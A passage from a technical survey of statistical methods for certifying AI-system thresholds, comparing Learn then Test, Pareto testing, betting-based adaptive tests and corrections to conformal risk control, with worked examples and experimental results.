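| Average loss below target, no test | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Fixed-sequence testing | none | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Bonferroni | none | none | 0.56 |

At the strictest target, neither Bonferroni nor fixed-sequence testing certified any thresholds, although safe ones existed. At the middle target, only fixed-sequence testing certified any. Choosing a threshold without testing always returned one, but did not control its risk. A confidence bound that covers all thresholds at once did even worse than Bonferroni.

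The difference was much smaller on real photographs. The system listed objects that might appear in each photograph, and the loss was the share of listed objects that were absent. With 4,000 calibration images, about 1,000 thresholds and a target of 50%, the median list had six objects with fixed-sequence testing and five with Bonferroni, and the 90th percentile was 13 objects with both.

The square-root formula helps explain this. With 4,000 cases, the simple Hoeffding margin is 0.017 for one test and 0.034 with a Bonferroni correction over 1,000 thresholds. Both are small compared with a target of 0.5. The choice of procedure matters more when the target is strict, the data are scarce or only a few thresholds are safe.

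Bonferroni's error rate also tends to fall further below the permitted level δ than that of fixed-sequence testing. Neighbouring thresholds with nearly the same losses tend to pass or fail together, so adding their separate error probabilities, as Bonferroni does, overstates the chance of a mistake. Fixed-sequence testing from a single starting point avoids this sum, so its error rate can be close to δ.

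### Pareto testing for several thresholds

A system with several thresholds can have thousands of possible settings. Pareto testing, the method of Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues, uses part of the calibration data to order them, which leaves less for the tests. Splitting the data in half increases the Hoeffding margin by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. For δ = 0.1, Bonferroni over 6,480 settings increases the margin by a factor of about 2.19, and splitting the data in half gives the smaller margin whenever there are more than ten settings.

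But a smaller margin doesn't help if fixed-sequence testing stops before it reaches a useful setting. Ordering the settings only by how safe they look can put dozens of safe but less useful ones first, and a single failure among them ends the search. Pareto testing drops any setting that another beats on both safety and usefulness, so each step along its order gives up some apparent safety for more usefulness.

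Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested this on BERT, an older language model with 12 layers. They combined 20 threshold values for input tokens, 18 for layers and 18 for attention heads, which gave the 6,480 settings. The risk was the loss of accuracy compared with the full model, and the aim was to minimize computation.

Across five text-classification tasks and all the targets tested, Pareto testing used the least computation among the methods with a guarantee. Fixed-sequence testing ordered only by apparent safety used more. A graph-based procedure over the three thresholds did well at strict targets but often fell behind at looser ones. On one task with plotted failure rates, two methods that did not correct for multiple tests missed the target in more than 10% of trials.

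Pareto testing can also reduce the number of settings the developer has to evaluate. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues used an optimisation program to choose which settings to try, rather than evaluating the full grid. With only 50 evaluations the results were reasonable, though the full grid was better at some targets.

### Testing by betting

Ordinary Learn then Test requires the developer to fix the number of calibration cases in advance. If the developer instead keeps adding cases until a threshold passes, each look at the data gives the threshold another chance to pass by luck. *Adaptive Learn-then-Test* (Zecchin, Park and Simeone, 2024) removes this restriction by using tests that remain valid however often the developer looks.

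Their tests work like a gambler betting that a threshold is safe. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. After a case with loss L, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + b(α − L),

where b is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1/(1 − α). The gambler may choose b from earlier cases but not from the current one. If the threshold is unsafe, the average loss exceeds α, so the expected multiplier is below 1. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. For δ = 0.1, the developer can certify the threshold as soon as the wealth reaches 10.

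With α = 0.1 and b = 0.5, a harmless case multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and an error multiplies it by 0.55. The threshold passes after 48 harmless cases in a row, and each error undoes about 12 harmless cases. The best bet depends on the true risk, which also determines roughly how long the test takes:

| True risk | Best bet b | Cases until wealth reaches 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | about 32 |
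| 0.04 | 0.67 | about 91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | about 970 |

A developer can therefore certify a very safe threshold quickly and use more data on a borderline one. If the bets are too large, the test can fail to certify a safe threshold. For example, with b = 0.5 and a true risk of 0.08, the wealth tends to shrink even though the threshold is safe. The developer doesn't know the best bet and has to estimate it from the losses so far.

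Adaptive Learn then Test keeps a separate wealth for each candidate and uses the results so far to decide which to test next. This choice affects how quickly the method finds safe candidates but not the guarantee. With a Bonferroni correction over 100 candidates, the required wealth rises from 10 to 1,000. Reaching 1,000 takes about three times as many cases as reaching 10, the same factor as for the Hoeffding margin.

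Zecchin and colleagues used the method to choose control policies that need real-world trials, and to choose prompts for a language model. They report that it performed as well as ordinary Learn then Test with a fraction of the testing rounds.

The saving depends on what each test requires. If a question-answering system scores one fixed answer, choosing which threshold to test saves no labels, though stopping early does. The saving is larger for an agent that needs a separate run at each threshold. In the earlier example with 50 thresholds and 200 tasks, dropping 40 thresholds after 20 tasks each would reduce the total from 10,000 runs to 2,800.

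Betting can also help when the calibration set is fixed. One of Kotte's methods calculates the final wealth for 22 orders of the cases and uses the lowest, so a lucky order can't produce a certificate. When only 10% of each data set was available for calibration, it certified 4.2% of combinations, compared with 1.1% for Hoeffding. With 25%, it certified more than Hoeffding did with 70%. Part of this advantage arises because Kotte's Hoeffding bound uses log(2/δ) where log(1/δ) would be enough, which makes its margin about 14% wider than necessary. Kotte also tried the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value. Of the 479 combinations it certified, six missed their targets on test data, well within the permitted 10%.

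### Weaker error control and cheaper labels

Zecchin and colleagues also offer a version that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of unsafe settings among those certified. This is easier to control than the family-wise error rate, but it may be too weak for safety. Suppose the procedure always certifies ten thresholds, of which only the loosest is unsafe. The false discovery rate is 10%, yet a developer who deploys the loosest certified threshold will always deploy an unsafe one.

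This version also uses the current wealth, which can fall as more data arrive, so a threshold can lose its certificate. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) argues that researchers should never lose a discovery by collecting more data. That requires using the highest wealth reached so far, and the adjustment that makes this valid reduces the test's power. The family-wise version uses the highest wealth without this adjustment, because Ville's inequality guarantees that 1 divided by the highest wealth is a valid p-value.

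Labels are often the most expensive part of calibration. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes how to combine betting tests with automatic labels, such as a language model's judgements. A smaller set of real labels corrects the bias of the automatic ones. If the automatic labels are accurate, the developer can certify a setting with fewer real labels.

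## Can conformal risk control be corrected instead of replaced?

A developer with a non-monotone loss can keep the rule of conformal risk control and lower its target. If the expected loss can exceed the target by at most 0.01, calibrating at 0.09 keeps the expected loss at or below 0.1. The smaller the excess the developer can prove, the less the target has to be lowered. Angelopoulos bounds the excess using the stability of the rule, Aldirawi and colleagues use the number of thresholds, and Prinster and colleagues use how smoothly the system changes with its setting.

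### Stability instead of monotonicity

Angelopoulos splits the original proof into two parts: monotonicity makes the rule stable, and stability gives the guarantee. The guarantee can therefore hold for a non-monotone loss if the rule is stable for some other reason.

Take all n + 1 cases, including the new one. As before, λ′ is the threshold chosen with all their losses known. Let λ̂₋ᵢ be the threshold that the developer's rule chooses from every case except case i. The rule is β-stable if

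E[average of Lᵢ(λ̂₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[average of Lᵢ(λ′)] + β,

where both averages run over the n + 1 cases. The theorem states that if the rule is β-stable and the expected loss at λ′ is at most α − β, then E[L(λ̂)] ≤ α. The proof is short:

1. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected loss at λ̂ therefore equals the left side, where each case takes a turn as the new one.
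2. By stability, the left side is at most β above the average loss at λ′.
3. The threshold λ′ treats all n + 1 cases alike, so the average loss there is the new case's expected loss at λ′, which is at most α − β.

For a monotone loss, steps 2 and 3 of the original proof give β = 0, and the theorem reduces to the original guarantee. In the coin-flip example with a thousand unsafe thresholds, β is about 0.09, nearly as large as the target of 0.1.

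The theorem also covers rules that set several parameters at once or minimize a loss instead of keeping it below α. In tumour segmentation, Angelopoulos chose the cut-off with the best average overlap between marked and true tumour pixels, and estimated β at about 0.00006. The developer of a safety filter might similarly want to minimize a combined loss for harmful answers and refusals. But the proven bound for such rules requires a convex loss, and a loss that jumps between 0 and 1 is not convex.

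### How large can the excess be?

Angelopoulos proves bounds on the excess for three kinds of loss under the rule without the added B. The examples in the table assume 1,000 calibration cases and a maximum loss of 1.

| Loss | Bound on the excess | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any bounded loss, m thresholds, zero loss at the strictest | of order √(log m / n) | 0.075 for m = 100 |
| Smooth loss whose average crosses α steeply | L/(s(n + 1)) | 0.010 for L = 5, s = 0.5 |
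| Linearized selective loss | 2·max(α, 1 − α)·E[K]/(n + 1) | 0.009 for α = 0.1, E[K] = 5 |

The bound for any bounded loss uses a union bound over thresholds and does not use stability. By Hoeffding's inequality, a threshold whose risk exceeds α + ε passes with probability at most exp(−2nε²). With m thresholds, the chance that any such threshold passes is at most m·exp(−2nε²). The expected loss is therefore at most α + ε + m·exp(−2nε²), and choosing ε to minimize this expression gives the bound.

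For a smooth loss, L is the fastest rate at which any case's loss can change with λ, and s is the rate at which the average loss falls as it crosses α. Leaving out one case changes the average by at most 1/(n + 1), which moves the crossing by at most 1/(s(n + 1)) and changes a case's loss by at most L/(s(n + 1)). The average must also stay clearly above α at looser thresholds, because otherwise leaving out one case could move the chosen threshold to a distant point where the average comes close to α.

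For the linearized selective loss, K is the largest number of places the threshold can move in the confidence ranking when one case is left out. In the earlier example of ten ranked answers, the loosest safe threshold at a target of 0.25 keeps the top eight. Removing any one of the six right answers moves that threshold up to fifth place.

When the score ranks answers well, the error rate crosses α quickly and K should be small. Angelopoulos tries to make this precise with an upper bound on E[K], the expected number of places where the running error rate lies in a narrow band just above α. This bound does not hold in general, because removing one error could let a much looser threshold pass while hundreds of thresholds between it and the original still fail. The threshold would then move hundreds of places, although only a few of them lie in the band.

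The bound on the selective error also needs correcting. Angelopoulos gives it as α + β, but β limits the linearized loss, so the selective error can exceed α by as much as β divided by the share of questions answered. For β = 0.006, that is 0.01 if the system answers 60% of questions and 0.06 if it answers 10%.

### Estimating β by resampling

In his experiments, Angelopoulos estimates β directly from its definition. He draws n + 1 cases with replacement from the calibration set, finds λ′, leaves out each case in turn, and records how much the average loss worsens. He averages this over many draws and subtracts the result from α, unless the result is negative.

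He compared the corrected rule with the uncorrected one and with Learn then Test at δ = 0.1, over 100 random resamplings of the data. On the image classifier, where he estimated β at 0.006, the correction raised accuracy from slightly below the 90% target to slightly above it. Learn then Test was much more conservative, and its results varied more. On tumour segmentation, where he estimated β at 0.00007, the corrected and uncorrected results overlapped almost entirely, and Learn then Test was again more conservative. Some of that difference is due to Learn then Test's stronger guarantee.

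The resampling estimate still lacks a proof, and there is reason to expect it to be too low when many thresholds behave independently. Resampling treats the calibration set as if it were the population, so a threshold that looked safe only by luck counts as truly safe, and the estimate misses part of the error. In the coin-flip example, a rough binomial calculation puts the average estimate at about 0.05, while the true β is about 0.09. The problem should matter less for a cut-off on one model's scores, because neighbouring thresholds produce nearly the same errors.

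Lowering the target from α to α − β can also remove the safe endpoint, because declining every question has a linearized selective loss of exactly α. The theorem's condition can then fail in draws where no threshold passes, although such draws should be rare with 1,000 images and a good classifier.

### A correction for the number of thresholds

Aldirawi and colleagues avoid estimating anything about the loss. For m thresholds and n independent calibration cases, they prove that the uncorrected rule satisfies E[L(λ̂)] ≤ α + D(m, n), where

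D(m, n) = B√(log(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2√(2n·log(2m))).

Let Δ be the largest gap, over all m thresholds, between the average calibration loss and the true risk. If a threshold passes, its average is at most α, so its risk is at most α + Δ. If none passes, the rule uses the strictest threshold, whose risk is at most α by assumption. The expected loss is therefore at most α + E[Δ], which is at most α + D by Hoeffding's inequality.

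To get an exact guarantee, the developer runs the rule at α − D. For B = 1 and 100 thresholds, the correction is:

| Calibration cases | D(100, n) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.056 |
| 5,000 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 |

Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that the rate √(log m / n) is sharp for this rule. When n is large enough, there are at least four thresholds, and log m is at most n, some loss has an expected value of at least α + c√(log m / n), where c depends only on α. In their construction, every threshold except the strictest has a risk slightly above α. The gap is small enough that some of these thresholds often pass by luck, which pushes the expected loss above α.

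The result concerns the rate, not the size of D. For α = 0.1, the constant in the proof is about 0.013, so with 100 thresholds and 1,000 cases the proven excess is only about 0.001. Calculated directly, the worst excess for the same kind of loss is about 0.018, roughly a third of D.

The result also applies only to the rule that picks the loosest passing threshold, and Aldirawi and colleagues do not claim that it holds for every rule. In their construction, as in the coin-flip example, a search that starts from the strictest threshold would rarely go wrong.

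### What an expectation guarantee costs without monotonicity

With 1,000 cases, 100 thresholds and α = 0.1, the corrected target is 0.044. After the correction for the new case, a threshold passes only if its average calibration loss is at most about 0.043, compared with 0.099 for a monotone loss. In the earlier model with steadily rising errors, the lower limit would leave nearly 590 of every 1,000 questions unanswered instead of 370.

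Learn then Test with Bonferroni and the simple Hoeffding p-value has almost the same limit, 0.041, because both methods apply the same inequality to the same 100 averages. The small 1/n margin of conformal risk control therefore comes from monotonicity, not from guaranteeing only the expected risk. Without monotonicity, the general correction needs about as large a margin as a high-probability guarantee.

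For losses of 0 or 1, testing is even the less conservative way to get an expectation guarantee. With the earlier conversion (a risk target of 1/11 and δ = 0.01), Bonferroni over 100 thresholds with exact binomial p-values allows up to 58 errors in 1,000 cases, while the corrected rule allows up to 42.

A standard bound on the expected maximum of several averages narrows the gap. It gives √(log m/(2n)), or 0.048 instead of 0.056, which raises the limit to 0.051. Aldirawi and colleagues offer a version that uses the largest standard deviation of the loss at any threshold. If that standard deviation is 0.3 and there are 200 thresholds and 5,000 cases, the correction falls from 0.027 to 0.015. But a loss of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation that low only when its risk is at most 10% or at least 90%. If the risk were at most 10% at every threshold, a developer with a 10% target would have nothing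 to calibrate. This version therefore helps mainly with fractional losses, and the developer has to know the standard deviation beforehand.

The correction's weakness is clearest at strict targets. For a 1% target and 100 thresholds, it needs about 32,000 calibration cases before any threshold can pass, even if the system makes no errors, while Bonferroni with exact binomial p-values needs 688.

If the loss is smooth, the bound from Aldirawi and colleagues no longer depends on the number of thresholds, but it still shrinks slowly as cases are added. With 1,000 cases, it is about 0.064 for any grid, provided each case's loss changes at an even rate and by at most 1 in total across the range of λ. Angelopoulos gets a much smaller figure for smooth losses because he also assumes a steep crossing.

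Users and topics may also change after calibration. Aldirawi and colleagues handle this by weighting each calibration case by how common it is in deployment relative to calibration. The correction grows in proportion to the largest weight. If the largest weight is 3, the correction for 100 thresholds and 1,000 calibration cases is 0.17, which exceeds a target of 0.10.

### Experiments with the correction

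Aldirawi and colleagues compared the correction with other methods on simulated data and in their object-detection test, which used COCO, a collection of labelled photographs. In the simulation, a system chose from ten possible labels for each case. The loss combined the share of chosen labels that were wrong with a penalty that rose and fell with the number chosen. The simulation used a target of 0.15, 10,000 calibration cases, 100 thresholds and 400 repetitions.

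| Method | Mean measured risk | Repetitions above 0.15 | Mean labels chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected rule | 0.147 | 10.5% | 1.26 |
| Correction by resampling | 0.144 | 3.2% | 1.14 |
| Monotonized loss | 0.142 | 0% | 1.07 |
| Correction by D | 0.128 | 0% | 0.64 |

The label sets in the last row average 0.64 labels, which means that the system chose no label in at least 36% of cases. The paper treats these small sets as a favourable result. But an empty set had the lowest possible loss, so a more cautious system gave fewer labels. Monotonization also had no repetitions above the target, and it let the system give more labels.

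On COCO, where the target was 0.33, caution made the sets larger instead of smaller. The rule corrected by D reported an average of 8.7 objects per image, compared with 5.1 for the uncorrected rule and 12.6 for monotonization, so the correction was less disruptive than monotonization here. The two experiments together suggest that the better choice depends on the loss, because monotonization is disruptive when stricter thresholds often do harm, while D is equally disruptive whatever the loss looks like.

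Aldirawi and colleagues emphasize how often the measured risk exceeded the target. On COCO this happened in about 48% of random splits with the uncorrected rule, 45% with a correction by resampling, 2% with monotonization and 1% with D. But the guarantee is about average risk, so a valid rule can exceed its target in nearly half of the splits. Measuring each risk on only 800 test images adds further variation. The relevant figure is the mean risk, which was close to 0.33 for the uncorrected rule and about 0.31 with D. In the simulation, the uncorrected rule's mean was below its target. Neither experiment therefore shows the uncorrected rule failing, and the rare exceedances with D show how much caution it adds.

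The exact guarantee for the corrected rule requires the strictest threshold to be safe at the lowered target. The simulation met this condition. On COCO, D is about 0.037, so the risk at the strictest threshold would have to be at most 0.293, but the measured risk was about 0.32. Aldirawi and colleagues write that they have not established that the condition holds, and their estimate suggests that it does not.

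The failure probably matters little. If the strictest threshold has a risk of at most 0.33, as estimated, then the risk is also at most 0.33 when no threshold passes. When one passes, its risk is at most 0.33 + (Δ − D), which exceeds the target only if Δ is unusually large. Hoeffding's inequality limits the expected excess from such draws to about 0.001, so the expected loss is at most about 0.331.

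### Letting an agent depart from a safe policy

Prinster and colleagues first adapt conformal risk control to losses that vary smoothly with the threshold λ. Their rule searches from the strict end and keeps the added B, so it is at least as strict as the usual rule. If a case's loss changes by at most K per unit of λ, and replacing one calibration case moves the chosen threshold by at most ε on average, the expected loss is at most α + Kε. A developer who knows K can restore the guarantee at α by setting a lower target, even if the rule is unstable.

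In a test on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, this rule held the average loss at or below every target over 25 random splits. The loss was the share of false claims among those kept. The rule also kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test or monotonization, and often many more. However, the theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes a smooth loss and this one jumps each time the filter removes a claim.

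Their second method, conformal policy control, avoids this problem by requiring smoothness of the agent instead of the loss. The developer starts with a safe policy, whose risk is at most α, and a new policy that may be more useful but has no safety record. For each action, the deployed policy takes the new policy's probability or the safe policy's probability multiplied by a cap, whichever is smaller. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.

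As an invented example, suppose an agent has three possible actions, and only action B does harm, in 10% of the cases where the agent takes it:

| Cap | Action A | Action B | Action C | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero (safe policy) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| None (new policy) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.020 |

The risk rises and then falls as the agent moves away from the safe policy. With a target of 0.04 and unlimited data, a search that starts from the safe policy stops at a cap of about 0.29 and never reaches the new policy, which is the safest of the four.

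The calibration data come from the safe policy, so the developer doesn't have to run the new one to estimate its risk. Each recorded case gets a weight wᵢ, the ratio of the action's probability under the candidate policy to its probability under the safe policy. A cap passes if

(w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ + w_max·B) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_max) ≤ α,

where w_max is the largest weight the new case could have. With all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary rule. Large weights make the correction for the new case expensive. With 1,000 recorded cases whose weights add up to 1,000, a w_max of 50 contributes 0.048 to the left side, almost half of a 10% target.

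For B = 1 and α below one half, the expected loss is guaranteed to be at most α + (1 − α)ε, where ε is the average relative change in the cap when one calibration case replaces another. For α = 0.1 and a 2% change, the bound is 0.118. The bound holds however the loss jumps, because the cap changes only how often the agent takes each action, and it does so smoothly.

This correction could suit agents whose later actions depend on earlier ones. If we treat a whole run as one action, its loss is fixed once the run is recorded, and changing the policy changes only how likely the run is. But the weights can become extreme. If the new policy makes each of 50 steps 10% more likely, the whole run becomes about 117 times as likely.

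The experiments did not include tool-using agents. In one, a model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in a synthetic test that imitates the design of biological molecules. The loss was 1 for a sequence that broke the test's rules. Without control, the share of such sequences quickly rose above 80%. The method kept it near the chosen levels, and with targets above 60% the search found slightly better sequences than without control, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. Results at such loose targets are weak evidence about safety at 1%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too much computation over many rounds of improvement, so Prinster and colleagues approximated them.

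### Adjusting the threshold during use

All these corrections rely on a calibration set that resembles later use. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, instead adjust the threshold after every question, using only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answers the system gives. They bound the accumulated violation, the number of wrong answers minus α times the number of answers. With high probability, the violation per question is at most of order √(log m / T) after T questions with m thresholds, even if an adversary picks each question after seeing the system's earlier behaviour. This bound shrinks slowly and is still about 0.10 with 1,000 thresholds, 15,000 questions and 90% confidence. In a simulated conversation of that length, with a target of 10%, GPT-5.4's selective error fell to about 11%, from 19% without abstention. In a stream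 of 60,000 trivia and search-engine questions, the selective error ended at 13.8% when 80% of the questions came from the harder, search-engine set. The guarantee also allows many early errors if the system makes up for them later, so it helps little when a single early error does lasting harm.
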